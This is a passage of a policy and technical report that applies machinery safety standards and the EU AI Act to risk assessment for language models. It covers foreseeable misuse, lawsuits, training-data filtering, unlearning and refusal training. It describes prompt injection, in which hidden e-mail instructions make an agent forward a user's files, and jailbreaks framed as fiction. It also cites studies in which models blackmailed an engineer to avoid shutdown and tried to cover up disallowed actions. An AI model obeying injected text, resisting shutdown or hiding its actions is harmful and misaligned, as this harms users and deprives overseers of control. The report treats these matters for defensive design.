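This arrangement suits a language model that other companies build into their own products. The model maker supplies a general-purpose model with built-in safety functions and instructions for using them, and the integrator who gives it a task makes a new assessment of the resulting system. The comparison is weaker for numerical limits, because a model maker has no equivalent of a robot arm's rated reach, payload and speed, from which an integrator can work out the worst the arm could do in a given cell. The model maker can report that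 the model answered 95 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, but that figure gives no upper limit on how bad the other answers are.

The comparison fails altogether for the chat assistant. A bare robot arm is useless on its own, but the maker of a general-purpose model often offers it through a chat window, where people use it without further integration. The chat assistant is a finished product even though it may lack a specific application, and its maker can't leave the assessment to an integrator because there isn't one.

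### Who has which duties under the AI Act

In Guide 51, a critical question is who carries out the risk assessment as a product moves along the supply chain. The AI Act assigns this task much as it is assigned for robots.

| Role | Industrial robot | Language model under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the general part | Robot maker: meets part 1 and supplies assembly instructions | Model maker: documents the model for the authorities and for system builders (Article 53) |
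| Gives it a task | Integrator: meets part 2 and supplies a handbook for the whole cell | System builder: carries the full provider duties if the task is high-risk |
| Puts it to use | Factory: follows the handbook, and must meet part 2 if it does the integration | Deployer: follows the instructions, and becomes the provider if it gives the system a high-risk purpose (Article 25) |

Article 53 requires the model maker to give system builders enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. This includes the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system it can go into. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a system builder that trains the model further generally becomes a model maker only if the extra training takes more than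 a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few builders come near that.

Under Article 25, a company that subscribes to a general chat assistant and starts using it for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must manage its risks. The company probably knows very little about how the model behaves, so the original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Article 53 may not help either, because it serves companies that build the model into their own systems, and this company only subscribes to the assistant.

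A disclaimer can thus leave the company with the duties while the original provider holds the knowledge needed to assess the risk. The rule is defensible if the provider also takes steps to prevent high-risk use. If the provider only issues a disclaimer, the people best placed to assess the risk have the least obligation to help. An assessor should therefore ask a deployer what information it received, as well as which party is legally responsible.

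### Two sample limits statements

Both products below are invented. The maker of the open assistant cannot credibly exclude health questions or companionship, so its statement includes them.

> This product is a chat assistant for the general public, which we run on our own servers. We intend it for writing, looking things up, tutoring, practical advice and help with programming. Many people will also ask it about symptoms, medicines and money, and some will treat it as a companion, so our assessment covers those uses too. Users must be at least 13, but we expect some younger children to use it. We assume users have no training or specialist knowledge. Other people exposed include anyone a user writes to or asks about. Foreseeable misuse includes acting on an answer without checking it. The assistant accepts text and images in the 12 languages we have tested. It can search the web but cannot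 send messages, spend money or change files outside the conversation. We will review this statement against usage data every six months, and before any change to the model or its tools.

The builder of the pharmacy tool can draw a much tighter boundary, and has given most of the limits a counterpart in the software.

> This tool helps community pharmacy staff check adults' prescriptions for dangerous combinations of medicines. Only pharmacists and pharmacy technicians who have completed our training receive an account. Patients do not use the tool but are exposed to its errors. A pharmacist reads every result before the pharmacy hands over a medicine. Foreseeable misuse includes approving a result unread at busy times. The tool reads the prescription record and one licensed medicines database. It has no free text box, will not open a child's record, and cannot change a record or place an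 order. It stops working if the database is more than seven days old. We repeat all our tests before adopting each new version of the model, and will withdraw the tool if the model maker stops supporting the version we have tested.

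## Deciding which misuse the designer must foresee

The two sample statements name one foreseeable misuse each: acting on an answer without checking it, and approving a result unread. A full assessment needs a longer list and a rule for deciding what belongs on it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and ISO 12100 uses nearly the same wording. A use counts if the designer could have predicted it, even if the user was careless or ignored the instructions. The definition does not mention the law or the user's motives, and this omission causes most of the difficulty in applying it to language models.

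### Predictable mistakes at a machine and in a chat window

The Standards Malaysia edition of ISO 12100 gives six examples of such behaviour, all of which have counterparts in the use of a language model.

| Behaviour in ISO 12100 | At a machine | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of the machine | A hand-held grinder kicks out of the operator's grip | An agent deletes e-mails faster than its user can follow |
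| Reflexes when something goes wrong | The operator grabs at a falling workpiece | The user clicks "approve" to get rid of an error message |
| Carelessness or poor concentration | The operator looks away while feeding wood | An employee pastes in a file that contains passwords |
| Taking the "line of least resistance" | The joiner skips the push stick for one short cut | A parent gives a child the dose a chatbot suggested, without checking the leaflet |
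| Pressure to keep the machine running | The operator clears a jam without switching off | A developer gives an agent full permissions because its requests for approval slow the work |
| Behaviour of certain people, such as children | A child presses the start button | A ten-year-old tells a chatbot her address because she thinks it is a friend |

Taking the line of least resistance is probably the most important of these for a chatbot. A parent with a feverish child can get a confident answer about a medicine dose in seconds, while checking it means finding the box and reading the small print. The parent also can't tell from the answer itself whether the dose is wrong. The designer therefore has to assume that many people will act on the answer without checking it.

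Pasting confidential data into a language model is similar. An employee who wants help with a spreadsheet formula finds it quicker to paste the whole sheet than to remove the customers' names, and the customers bear the loss if the data leaks. Only Guide 51's broader definition of harm covers that loss, so the designer of a language model should use that definition.

The second draft of the revised ISO 12100 adds psychological stress to the example about carelessness. On a factory floor, this means an operator who is rattled or overworked. A chatbot also has users who open it because they are in distress. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die, instead of phoning a person, may be using it in a way its maker never intended, but the maker can easily foresee that use.

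Guide 51 counts the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities as predictable. It also requires standards writers to consider uses that are predictable from users' collective experience. They must take particular care with products that vulnerable consumers use, whether or not the supplier intended the product for them. Vulnerability can come from age, poor literacy, a physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. A minimum age in the terms of use therefore changes who the intended users are without changing the foreseeable ones. A chatbot may be on the family tablet, where children can reach it more easily than a bench saw in a locked workshop.

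### Good faith as the boundary

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to settle the vocabulary in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021). The document is guidance for people who write standards. It is not mandatory, and it offers "common understandings" in place of formal definitions. It sorts the use of a product into four groups:

- **Intended use** follows the manufacturer's information.
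- **Other expected use** goes beyond that information, but nobody could fairly call it misuse.
- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** departs from the information, but results from lawful and readily predictable behaviour.
- **Other misuse, or abuse,** is use that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate, or that the user knows to be unlawful.

Health questions and companionship fit best under "other expected use", unless the model's maker has already included them in the intended use. Both are too common to treat as the user's mistake.

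The guidance describes foreseeable misuse as use in good faith. Such misuse can be deliberate, as when a joiner takes off a guard to finish a job or a developer switches off an agent's requests for approval. ISO 12100 requires the risk estimate to account for people's incentives to bypass a protective measure, for instance because it slows them down or they don't consider it suitable for its function. Someone who gets past a chatbot's refusal by pretending to write a novel may also be acting in good faith, if their motive is curiosity or despair rather than crime.

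Standards writers are supposed to predict misuse from experience with the same or similar products, accident information and common knowledge of how people behave. A model maker can use logs from earlier models, incident reports and complaints about competitors. Later chatbot makers can't plead ignorance of how people would use their products, as the maker of the first chatbot perhaps could.

The guidance lets each standards committee decide whether its standard covers foreseeable misuse, subject to the relevant law. KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, argues in *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* that standards should cover such misuse because machinery law already requires manufacturers to consider it.

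Standards writers and manufacturers do not need to consider abuse, except in some areas such as security. Abuse includes both uses that nobody could predict and uses that the user knows to be illegal. Grouping these together hardly matters for a hammer, because the designer can do little about either. It does matter for a language model, since some illegal uses, such as fraud, are easy to predict.

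### Attacks and illegal use in the machinery standards

ISO/TR 22100-4 (2018), a technical report on machinery cyber security, draws a similar line. It places intentional abuse outside the scope of ISO 12100 and its risk assessment, but calls it reasonable for manufacturers to consider such threats as well. For example, the ordinary assessment covers a technician who mistypes a setting and makes a press run at a dangerous speed, but not a criminal who deliberately sets the same speed over the internet, even though the press and the injury are the same.

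The second draft of ISO 12100 would explicitly exclude from the risk assessment any misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable, but would require the designer to consider cyber threats that could affect safety. The draft treats a cybersecurity breach as a possible trigger of a hazardous event, not as a new hazard. For the press, the designer has already listed the dangerous speed and adds the intruder as another way the press could reach it.

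The third draft keeps cyber threats within its scope and leaves the definition of foreseeable misuse unchanged, according to the preview in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026). The preview omits clause 4, where the second draft excluded illegal misuse, and IBF Solutions' summary of changes does not mention the exclusion. Anyone who wants to rely on the exclusion should check whether it appears in the full text of the third draft, and bear in mind that neither version is final.

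Some attacks on an agent closely resemble a cyber attack on a machine. If a stranger hides instructions in an e-mail and the agent follows them, an outsider has taken over the controls and the user has done nothing wrong. The builder should list what the agent could do, such as forwarding private files, and add the malicious e-mail as a possible trigger. The drafts' provision on cyber threats does not obviously cover a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a convincing fake letter from a bank, because he uses an ordinary account and attacks the bank's customers rather than the chatbot's controls.

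### The AI Act's wider definition

The AI Act has its own definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Like Guide 51, it counts unintended uses that result from predictable human behaviour, and adds those that result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". A later version of the article, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has the same definition of misuse.

The Act's definition includes interaction with other systems, which fills a gap in Guide 51. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent negotiates with a seller's AI agent, and each treats the other's messages as new instructions. They could agree on an absurd order without any person acting. Guide 51's definition relies on predictable human behaviour, which is absent here, so the builder of an agent should use the Act's definition even where the Act's high-risk rules do not apply.

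The Act's definition also does not require the user to act lawfully or in good faith, so read literally, it includes predictable crimes. Its practical reach is narrower, because the high-risk rules in Article 9 apply only to certain systems, and misuse is measured against the provider's declared purpose.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act defines systemic risk partly by the harm that a model causes, or could foreseeably cause, to people's health, safety and rights, to public security or to society at large, whatever the model's intended purpose. A model maker with duties under this part of the Act can't leave weapons work out of its risk assessment just because its terms of use forbid it.

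### A separate analysis for fraud and weapons

Bad-faith misuse is deliberate use for a purpose that the user knows to be unlawful or harmful to others. If the machinery assessment leaves it out, another analysis has to cover it. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the closest thing to a manual for that analysis. It is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, the US standards agency. A "dual-use" model here is one that is useful for ordinary work but could also pose a serious risk to security or public safety.

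The draft covers deliberate misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyber attacks, and sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. It leaves out accidental harm, so it covers roughly what the good-faith definition excludes. Smaller crimes can still fall outside both. A man who uses a chatbot to write love letters that trick one pensioner out of her savings is acting in bad faith, but his fraud is probably too small to count as a serious risk to public safety. A designer's own security analysis also needs to include stalking, harassment and everyday fraud.

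The draft sets seven objectives for the developer: to identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access where necessary, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond to misuse afterwards, and disclose how it did all this. The order resembles ISO 12100's, but the risk estimate differs because it depends on what malicious people want, what resources they have and what stands in their way, as well as on the model. It covers only marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what such people could already do.

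The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives no formula, but its reasoning fits a simple one. Many serious crimes need a chain of steps, and a model helps with only some of them. If N people try, and p₁ to pₖ are the chances of completing each step after the ones before it, then

expected successes = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose an attack requires a design, materials, production and delivery, and the chances of success at each step are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The chance of completing all four is 0.003, so ten attempts give 0.03 expected successes. Now suppose a model raises the chance of a working design to 0.6 and leads ten more people to try. Expected successes rise to 0.18, so the marginal risk is 0.15. If the authorities then tighten controls so that the chance of getting the materials falls from 0.1 to 0.01, expected successes drop to 0.018, which is lower than before the model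 existed. This is why the institute warns that existing controls on physical materials may matter much more than the model.

Real values for these numbers are very hard to get. Testers rarely have a determined attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and a realistic test may itself be dangerous or unethical. Information about weapons is often secret. According to the draft, a model can also look dangerous in a cheap test but not in a more realistic one. Accident records help less than they do with saws, because a person who wants to do harm can change methods when one stops working.

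### Should the duty include bad-faith misuse?

There is a good case for dropping the good-faith limit. Guide 51's definition requires only that the behaviour be predictable, and fraud with a chatbot is easy to predict. A designer who treats security as a separate exercise may also never do it, especially if the governing document describes it as merely reasonable. EU legislators have already ignored the limit for one harm. Their 2026 ban on non-consensual sexual images can apply to AI systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable.

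A further argument is that the boundary depends on the user's motive, which the designer can judge only from the user's words. A nurse, a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets, a person in despair and a poisoner can all ask how much of a medicine is fatal. Only the poisoner falls outside the good-faith definition, but the assessment already includes the hazard, a correct answer about a lethal dose, because the other three can ask the same question.

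The case against including criminal misuse is that the three-step method does not work well on criminals. The third step, warning users about the remaining risks, is useless because telling a fraudster that fraud is illegal does not make fraud less likely, and a detailed account of the remaining weaknesses could help him. The usual factors for estimating probability are also suited to accidents and don't account for some attackers' ability to adapt to safeguards. The requirement would also be unfair, since nobody expects a knife maker to prevent stabbings. A language model that could not assist any crime would be of little use to locksmiths, crime novelists or people who test software for security flaws.

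The knife comparison is weaker than it looks because a knife maker has no control over a knife after selling it, whereas a company that hosts a model takes part in every use and can refuse. This supports giving the company a duty to address misuse, but does not make the three-step method the right way to meet it. It is better to keep the machinery definition for good-faith misuse, require a security analysis alongside it, and base both on a single list of hazards. An assessor should reject an assessment that excludes bad-faith misuse without identifying the document that covers it.

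### Misuse as a defence in court

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him over months of conversation, and claims defective design and failure to warn. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse and his unauthorised, unintended and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. It cited terms that barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

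By the machinery definitions, only one of those labels matters, because foreseeable misuse is unintended by definition and often breaks the supplier's rules. The test is whether OpenAI could have predicted that a distressed teenager would confide in a chatbot and look for ways past its refusals, and under Guide 51 it clearly could have. California's standard jury instruction on product misuse similarly requires the defendant to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Even if the misuse was foreseeable, the family must still prove that a product defect helped cause the death.

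Several state attorneys general sued OpenAI on broader grounds in 2026, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. Most of the alleged harms involve people acting in good faith, but violence against others does not, so the states' claims fall on both sides of the boundary that the standards bodies drew.

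The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. The directive's recitals extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and give two examples similar to those in ISO 12100, a machine user losing concentration and the behaviour of children. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but a third party's contribution does not reduce the maker's liability for a defect. If an agent obeys hidden instructions in an e-mail, its maker therefore can't count on avoiding liability by blaming whoever wrote them.

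It is less certain whether the directive covers a chatbot's wrong answer. The recitals state that information is not a product, so a defendant could argue that bad advice is outside the directive. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice.

### Sorting six uses

A designer can sort each proposed use with five questions, and an assessor can use the same questions to check the result.

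1. Is it covered by the limits statement, or is it an ordinary use that nobody would call misuse? If so, assess it with the other normal uses.
2. If not, could any likely user readily behave this way, including a child or someone in distress? Could it result from interaction with another system? If there is no sign of either, write down the reasons and look again at the next review.
3. Would the user know that the purpose is unlawful, or mean to harm someone else? If not, the use is foreseeable misuse and goes through the three steps. If so, it goes to the security analysis.
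4. Could an outsider cause the same harm through an innocent user's product? If so, add the attack to the safety assessment as a possible trigger, and use the security analysis to estimate how likely it is.
5. Could people acting in good faith reach the same hazard as people acting in bad faith? If so, it belongs in both analyses.

The table applies them to six uses of a general-purpose assistant. The last one assumes a version that can read and send e-mail.

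| Use | Predictable? | Bad faith? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent gives a child the dose a chatbot suggested, without checking it | Yes | No | Foreseeable misuse |
| An employee pastes in a customer list to get a formula fixed | Yes | No | Foreseeable misuse, with harm as Guide 51 defines it |
| A 14-year-old in crisis asks about methods of suicide and says it is for a story | Yes | No | Foreseeable misuse |
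| A fraudster orders 500 personalised e-mails in a bank's name | Yes | Yes, by the user | Security analysis |
| Someone asks for help in making a nerve agent | Yes, though rare | Yes, by the user | Security analysis |
| The assistant obeys instructions that a stranger hid in an e-mail, and forwards the user's files | Yes | Yes, by the stranger | Both analyses |

The 14-year-old's case is the easiest of the six to misclassify. The only person in danger is the child, who belongs to a group that Guide 51 names. A designer might still group this case with the fraudster's, because the child deliberately invents a story to get past a refusal.

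The two analyses can also conflict. If the security team blocks every question about lethal doses to stop a poisoner, a parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets gets no help. Under ISO 12100, the designer must repeat the risk assessment and reduction process when a protective measure creates a new hazard, so the hazard list must also include refusing to help that parent.

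## Step one: removing hazards from the model itself

Once the hazard list is complete, the designer has to reduce the risks, starting with changes to the product itself. On a press, an assessor can easily tell such a change from a guard because a narrower gap looks different from a bolted-on cover. In a language model, knowledge and the tendency to refuse requests for it are stored in the same weights, so the assessor needs another way to tell them apart.

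### The safeguards-off test

In this report, a measure counts as inherently safe design if it removes or weakens the hazard even with every safeguard switched off. A press with a gap too narrow for a finger meets this test because it is safe even with all its covers off. A saw that retracts its blade when it senses a finger does not, because the blade is just as dangerous once the sensor is off.

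To run the test on a language model, the assessor turns off the content classifiers, removes the system prompt and asks for something hazardous. If the model refuses, it may lack the hazardous knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have been trained to refuse. The model maker can often find out which by testing a copy saved before the refusal training.

The assessor can also train the model a little further. If the model can answer hazardous questions after training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, it had the knowledge all along. Training on hazardous text is hard to interpret, because the text itself teaches the hazard. The useful measurement in that case is how much of the text the model needs to match an untreated model. This measurement is a matter of degree, which suits a standard that counts reducing a hazard, as well as eliminating it, as a design measure.

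### Filtering the training text

A model learns virology from text about virology, so the most direct design measure is to leave that text out, but it is hard to find among hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons in two stages. A simple keyword search first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which caught about 8 percent of the main training text. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and put those that contained only ordinary biology back into the training text. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

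The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on all the text, and another on the text without the flagged documents. For a third, the classifier let some of those documents back in during the last phase of training. The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

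The filtering also held up when the researchers tried to undo it. Training on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. That attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect good training material to be scarcer than computing power. The question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

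Filtering failed when the researchers put a summary of a relevant biology paper in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about the paper well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool could look up the same facts without a model. That point is fair for a single fact, but weaker when the model also explains the paper and combines it with others. Filtering therefore provides less protection in a chat assistant that searches the web, like the one in the first sample limits statement, than in the same model offline.

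Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole training documents. They had good reason to think small scraps of text matter, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous. A classifier marked medical tokens by their context, since "virus" can be a term in medicine or computer security. The most effective version replaced each marked token with a blank.

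They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was by a factor of more than 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. Both filters lowered the model's scores on two sets of medical exam questions to around chance. Token filtering slightly reduced its performance in biology and had no measurable effect on other subjects.

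However, the filtered models still answered medical questions. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and others gave fluent answers that were completely false. In a public chatbot, such answers would replace one hazard with another. The remedy is to train the model to decline these questions. After this training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

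It isn't clear how well these results carry over to the largest commercial models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew from 61 million weights to 1.8 billion. But bigger models learn more from fewer examples, so the documents a filter misses could matter more. Filters also flag harmless text, which made up more than half of what O'Brien's classifier flagged, according to figures in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists cost, errors and damage to the quality of the training text as obstacles.

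Current practice is often more modest than the experiments. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text and leaving filters aimed at individual harms for later. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. An assessor should ask for both. Filtering adds so little to the cost of training a new model that cost is a weak excuse for skipping it, though it is a much stronger one when a developer would have to retrain a finished model from scratch.

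### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter needs to catch nearly everything. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried a method that tolerates more mistakes. They reserved a small share of the model's weights for the unwanted subject, directed what the model learned about that subject into those weights during training, and then set them to zero to remove it.

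The method sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

| Training text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Clearly about the unwanted subject | Only the reserved weights change |
| Clearly about something else | The reserved weights are set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them |
| Uncertain | All the weights can change |

The last row shows the method's advantage over a filter. Once the reserved weights start to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also changes mostly those weights. The researchers showed this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When they deliberately left some Spanish text unlabelled, the filtered model quickly learned the language, while the model with reserved weights lost much less of its protection.

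A later experiment used a reserved-weights model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, and removed biology from it. For the same loss of biology, the model kept more of its other knowledge than models trained on filtered data did. It needed about 6 percent more computing power to reach a given level of general knowledge. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of biology text. This was no better than the result with a strict filter, but that filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the reserved-weights model kept.

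*Gradient Routing* (2024) applied an earlier version of the idea to a larger model, with 700 million weights. It steered just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", into the reserved weights. After those weights were removed and the model was retrained on virology, its error on weapons-related biology was still up by 0.182, compared with 0.032 on general text.

Under the safeguards-off test, confinement counts as design only once the maker has deleted the reserved weights. A company could keep the complete model for vetted laboratories and give everyone else the version without the virology. The complete copy would still contain the hazard and would need its own assessment. The tested models are tiny by commercial standards, so this evidence does not show that the method is ready for a large product.

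### Unlearning after training

Most makers already have a trained model and would prefer not to start again. Unlearning is the attempt to erase a subject from such a model by training it further. In a common method, RMU, this training pushes the numbers the model computes internally towards a random pattern when the text concerns the unwanted subject, and holds them steady for other text. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, similarly diverts the model's internal processing of harmful material.

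These methods can suppress hazardous knowledge without removing it from the model. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, circuit breaking suppressed the answers better than filtering did. But when the researchers trained the treated models on Wikipedia text, which teaches nothing about weapons, the protection rapidly stopped working. Rathi and Radford saw the same weakness in RMU. Their largest RMU-treated model started out worse at medical text than the filtered models, but needed only one-thirteenth as much retraining as the token-filtered model to recover. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, an RMU-treated model recovered after 13 million tokens.

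The usual explanation is that further training changes how a model uses its knowledge far more easily than it changes the knowledge itself. Pretraining spreads a subject across many weights that also serve other subjects, so a short course of extra training teaches the model to answer wrongly, which is easier than removing the knowledge. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a series of four experiments, found that unlearning worked poorly wherever the unwanted knowledge and harmless skills shared the same weights. Locating the knowledge first and editing only there gave no clear advantage over untargeted edits.

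Unlearning therefore belongs with the safeguards unless a maker can show that the knowledge does not return after retraining. It may still be worth having. Circuit breaking covered the gap that filtering left, because it also stopped models from answering when the prompt contained the facts, and the two methods together held up best against most attacks. Even together, they did not stop an attacker who retrained the model and then supplied the facts.

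### Whether a trained refusal is design or a guard

Behaviour training, including the training that produces refusals, arguably counts as design because it changes the product itself and adds no separate part. When the model runs on the maker's own servers, users have no setting that turns the training off. Schuett put further training against toxic text in the first of the three steps for much the same reason.

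Refusal training is arguably a guard, because it leaves the underlying hazard in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports the view that safety training often adds a "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. Users get past the wrapper with clever wording, and anyone with the weights can usually remove it with a few hundred steps of training. A refusal to explain nerve agents is like the hood on a bench saw, which protects people while it is in place but does not change the blade.

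Both arguments are right, but they apply to different hazards. In the nerve agent example, the hazard is knowledge that a user could take away and apply. With an assistant that insults people unprompted, or an agent that deletes a colleague's files to finish a job sooner, the hazard is the model's tendency to act that way. Training that weakens the tendency weakens the hazard, so it can count as design. Filtering the training text seems poorly suited to such tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of that text, while a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge.

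For conduct, the test is whether the better behaviour persists in situations that the training did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this using fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained why the AI was behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more such examples to about 1 percent.

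In a different set of examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice produced as good a test score as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The advice also produced the best score on a broader audit of bad behaviour, whereas the near-copies had not improved the audit results. A maker that trains on its own test can therefore get an excellent score for an agent that is hardly safer, which would mislead an assessor who sees only the score.

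Other findings are less encouraging. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. System builders routinely rename the assistant, so they should repeat the maker's tests under the new name. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment that trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. After further training in reasoning, the choice of documents made no substantial difference on realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic had better results with a similar technique, cutting blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, but the two companies used different models, documents and tests. Seven months after the Anthropic study, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) listed unwanted behaviour that training had not prevented in Claude and other AI systems,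 including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

A designer can reasonably claim behaviour training as a design measure for the model's own conduct, but only to the extent that tests unlike the training support the claim. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. The hazard therefore stays on the list with a lower estimated risk, and the designer still has to limit what the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. When a model is trained to refuse to share knowledge that a user could misuse, the designer should list the refusal as a safeguard, no matter how deeply it is trained into the weights.

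### When the hazard is the function

The main objection to removing hazards from the model is that the knowledge that makes it useful can also be dangerous. The chemistry that helps a student pass an exam can help a poisoner. If the maker removes everything that might do harm, a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets gets no useful answer. On this view, step one has little to offer a general-purpose model, and designers should go straight to safeguards.

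Many hazards cannot be removed from a model without also removing a useful function. No filter can remove the ability to write a fraudulent letter from a bank and leave the ability to write a real one. But often the hazard and the function only partly overlap. A kitchen knife with a rounded tip still slices onions well but is much worse for stabbing. For each hazard, the designer's job is to look for something that, like the knife's tip, can be removed with little loss of function, by asking who else needs the same knowledge.

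| Hazard | Who else needs the knowledge or skill | What the designer can do in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting a private person's address | Hardly anyone | Remove such data from the training text |
| Details of making a virus spread more easily | A small number of specialists | Filter them out, and serve the specialists separately |
| Lethal doses of common medicines | Parents, nurses and pharmacists | Keep the knowledge and rely on later steps |
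| Finding flaws in software | Everyone who has to fix them | Keep it in most models, or leave it out of one that never handles code |
| Writing a convincing letter in a bank's name | Anyone who writes business letters | Nothing useful |

Virology shows that hazardous knowledge can be removed, but that removal can also weaken related subjects. O'Brien's filtered models lost weapons-related knowledge without measurable damage to unrelated subjects, but Rathi and Radford's token filter removed some of their model's knowledge of biology, the subject nearest to the one they targeted. Because the damage is likely to fall on neighbouring subjects, an assessor should look for test results there rather than rely on a good average across history, law and physics. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* suggests breaking the links between the steps in making a weapon instead of erasing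 the individual facts. This is still only a proposal, but it may be more selective, since many of those facts are harmless and useful.

A filtered model's ability to use facts it never learned, when they are supplied as text, can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model's maker could keep specialist knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. For example, the maker could give toxicology data to a poisons centre but not to an anonymous account. This works only while the maker runs the model, and it depends on deciding correctly whom to trust.

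System builders can also choose a smaller or more specialised model, much as a machine designer can choose a less powerful engine. This requires no research. Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights were too weak to give useful results on medical exams, even without filtering. A company that wants to sort incoming e-mail into six folders doesn't need a model that can discuss organic chemistry, and using one would add a hazard for no benefit.

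Smaller models also make more mistakes at their intended task. In the pharmacy tool, a weak model might misread a prescription and miss a dangerous drug combination, and that risk would outweigh the benefit of its knowing less about explosives. The builder should compare candidates on the tool's own task, choose the least capable one that does it reliably, and keep the results. The maker of the open chat assistant has much less choice, because people use it for nearly everything. It can remove private data and some specialist weapons knowledge, but it has to record why the model keeps the ability to state lethal doses and write fraudulent letters, and then consider how the rest of the product can reduce those risks.

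## Step one: limiting what the surrounding system can do

A designer who has to leave a hazard in the weights can often still limit what the surrounding software does with the model's output. This counts as inherently safe design if the finished product lacks the means to do the harm, as with the York group's assistant that has no send command.

Machine designers do something similar when they keep the force of a moving part too low to hurt anyone, or limit its mass and speed. ISO 12100 counts both as inherently safe design, and the second draft of its revision keeps them. The energy of a moving part is

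E = ½mv²

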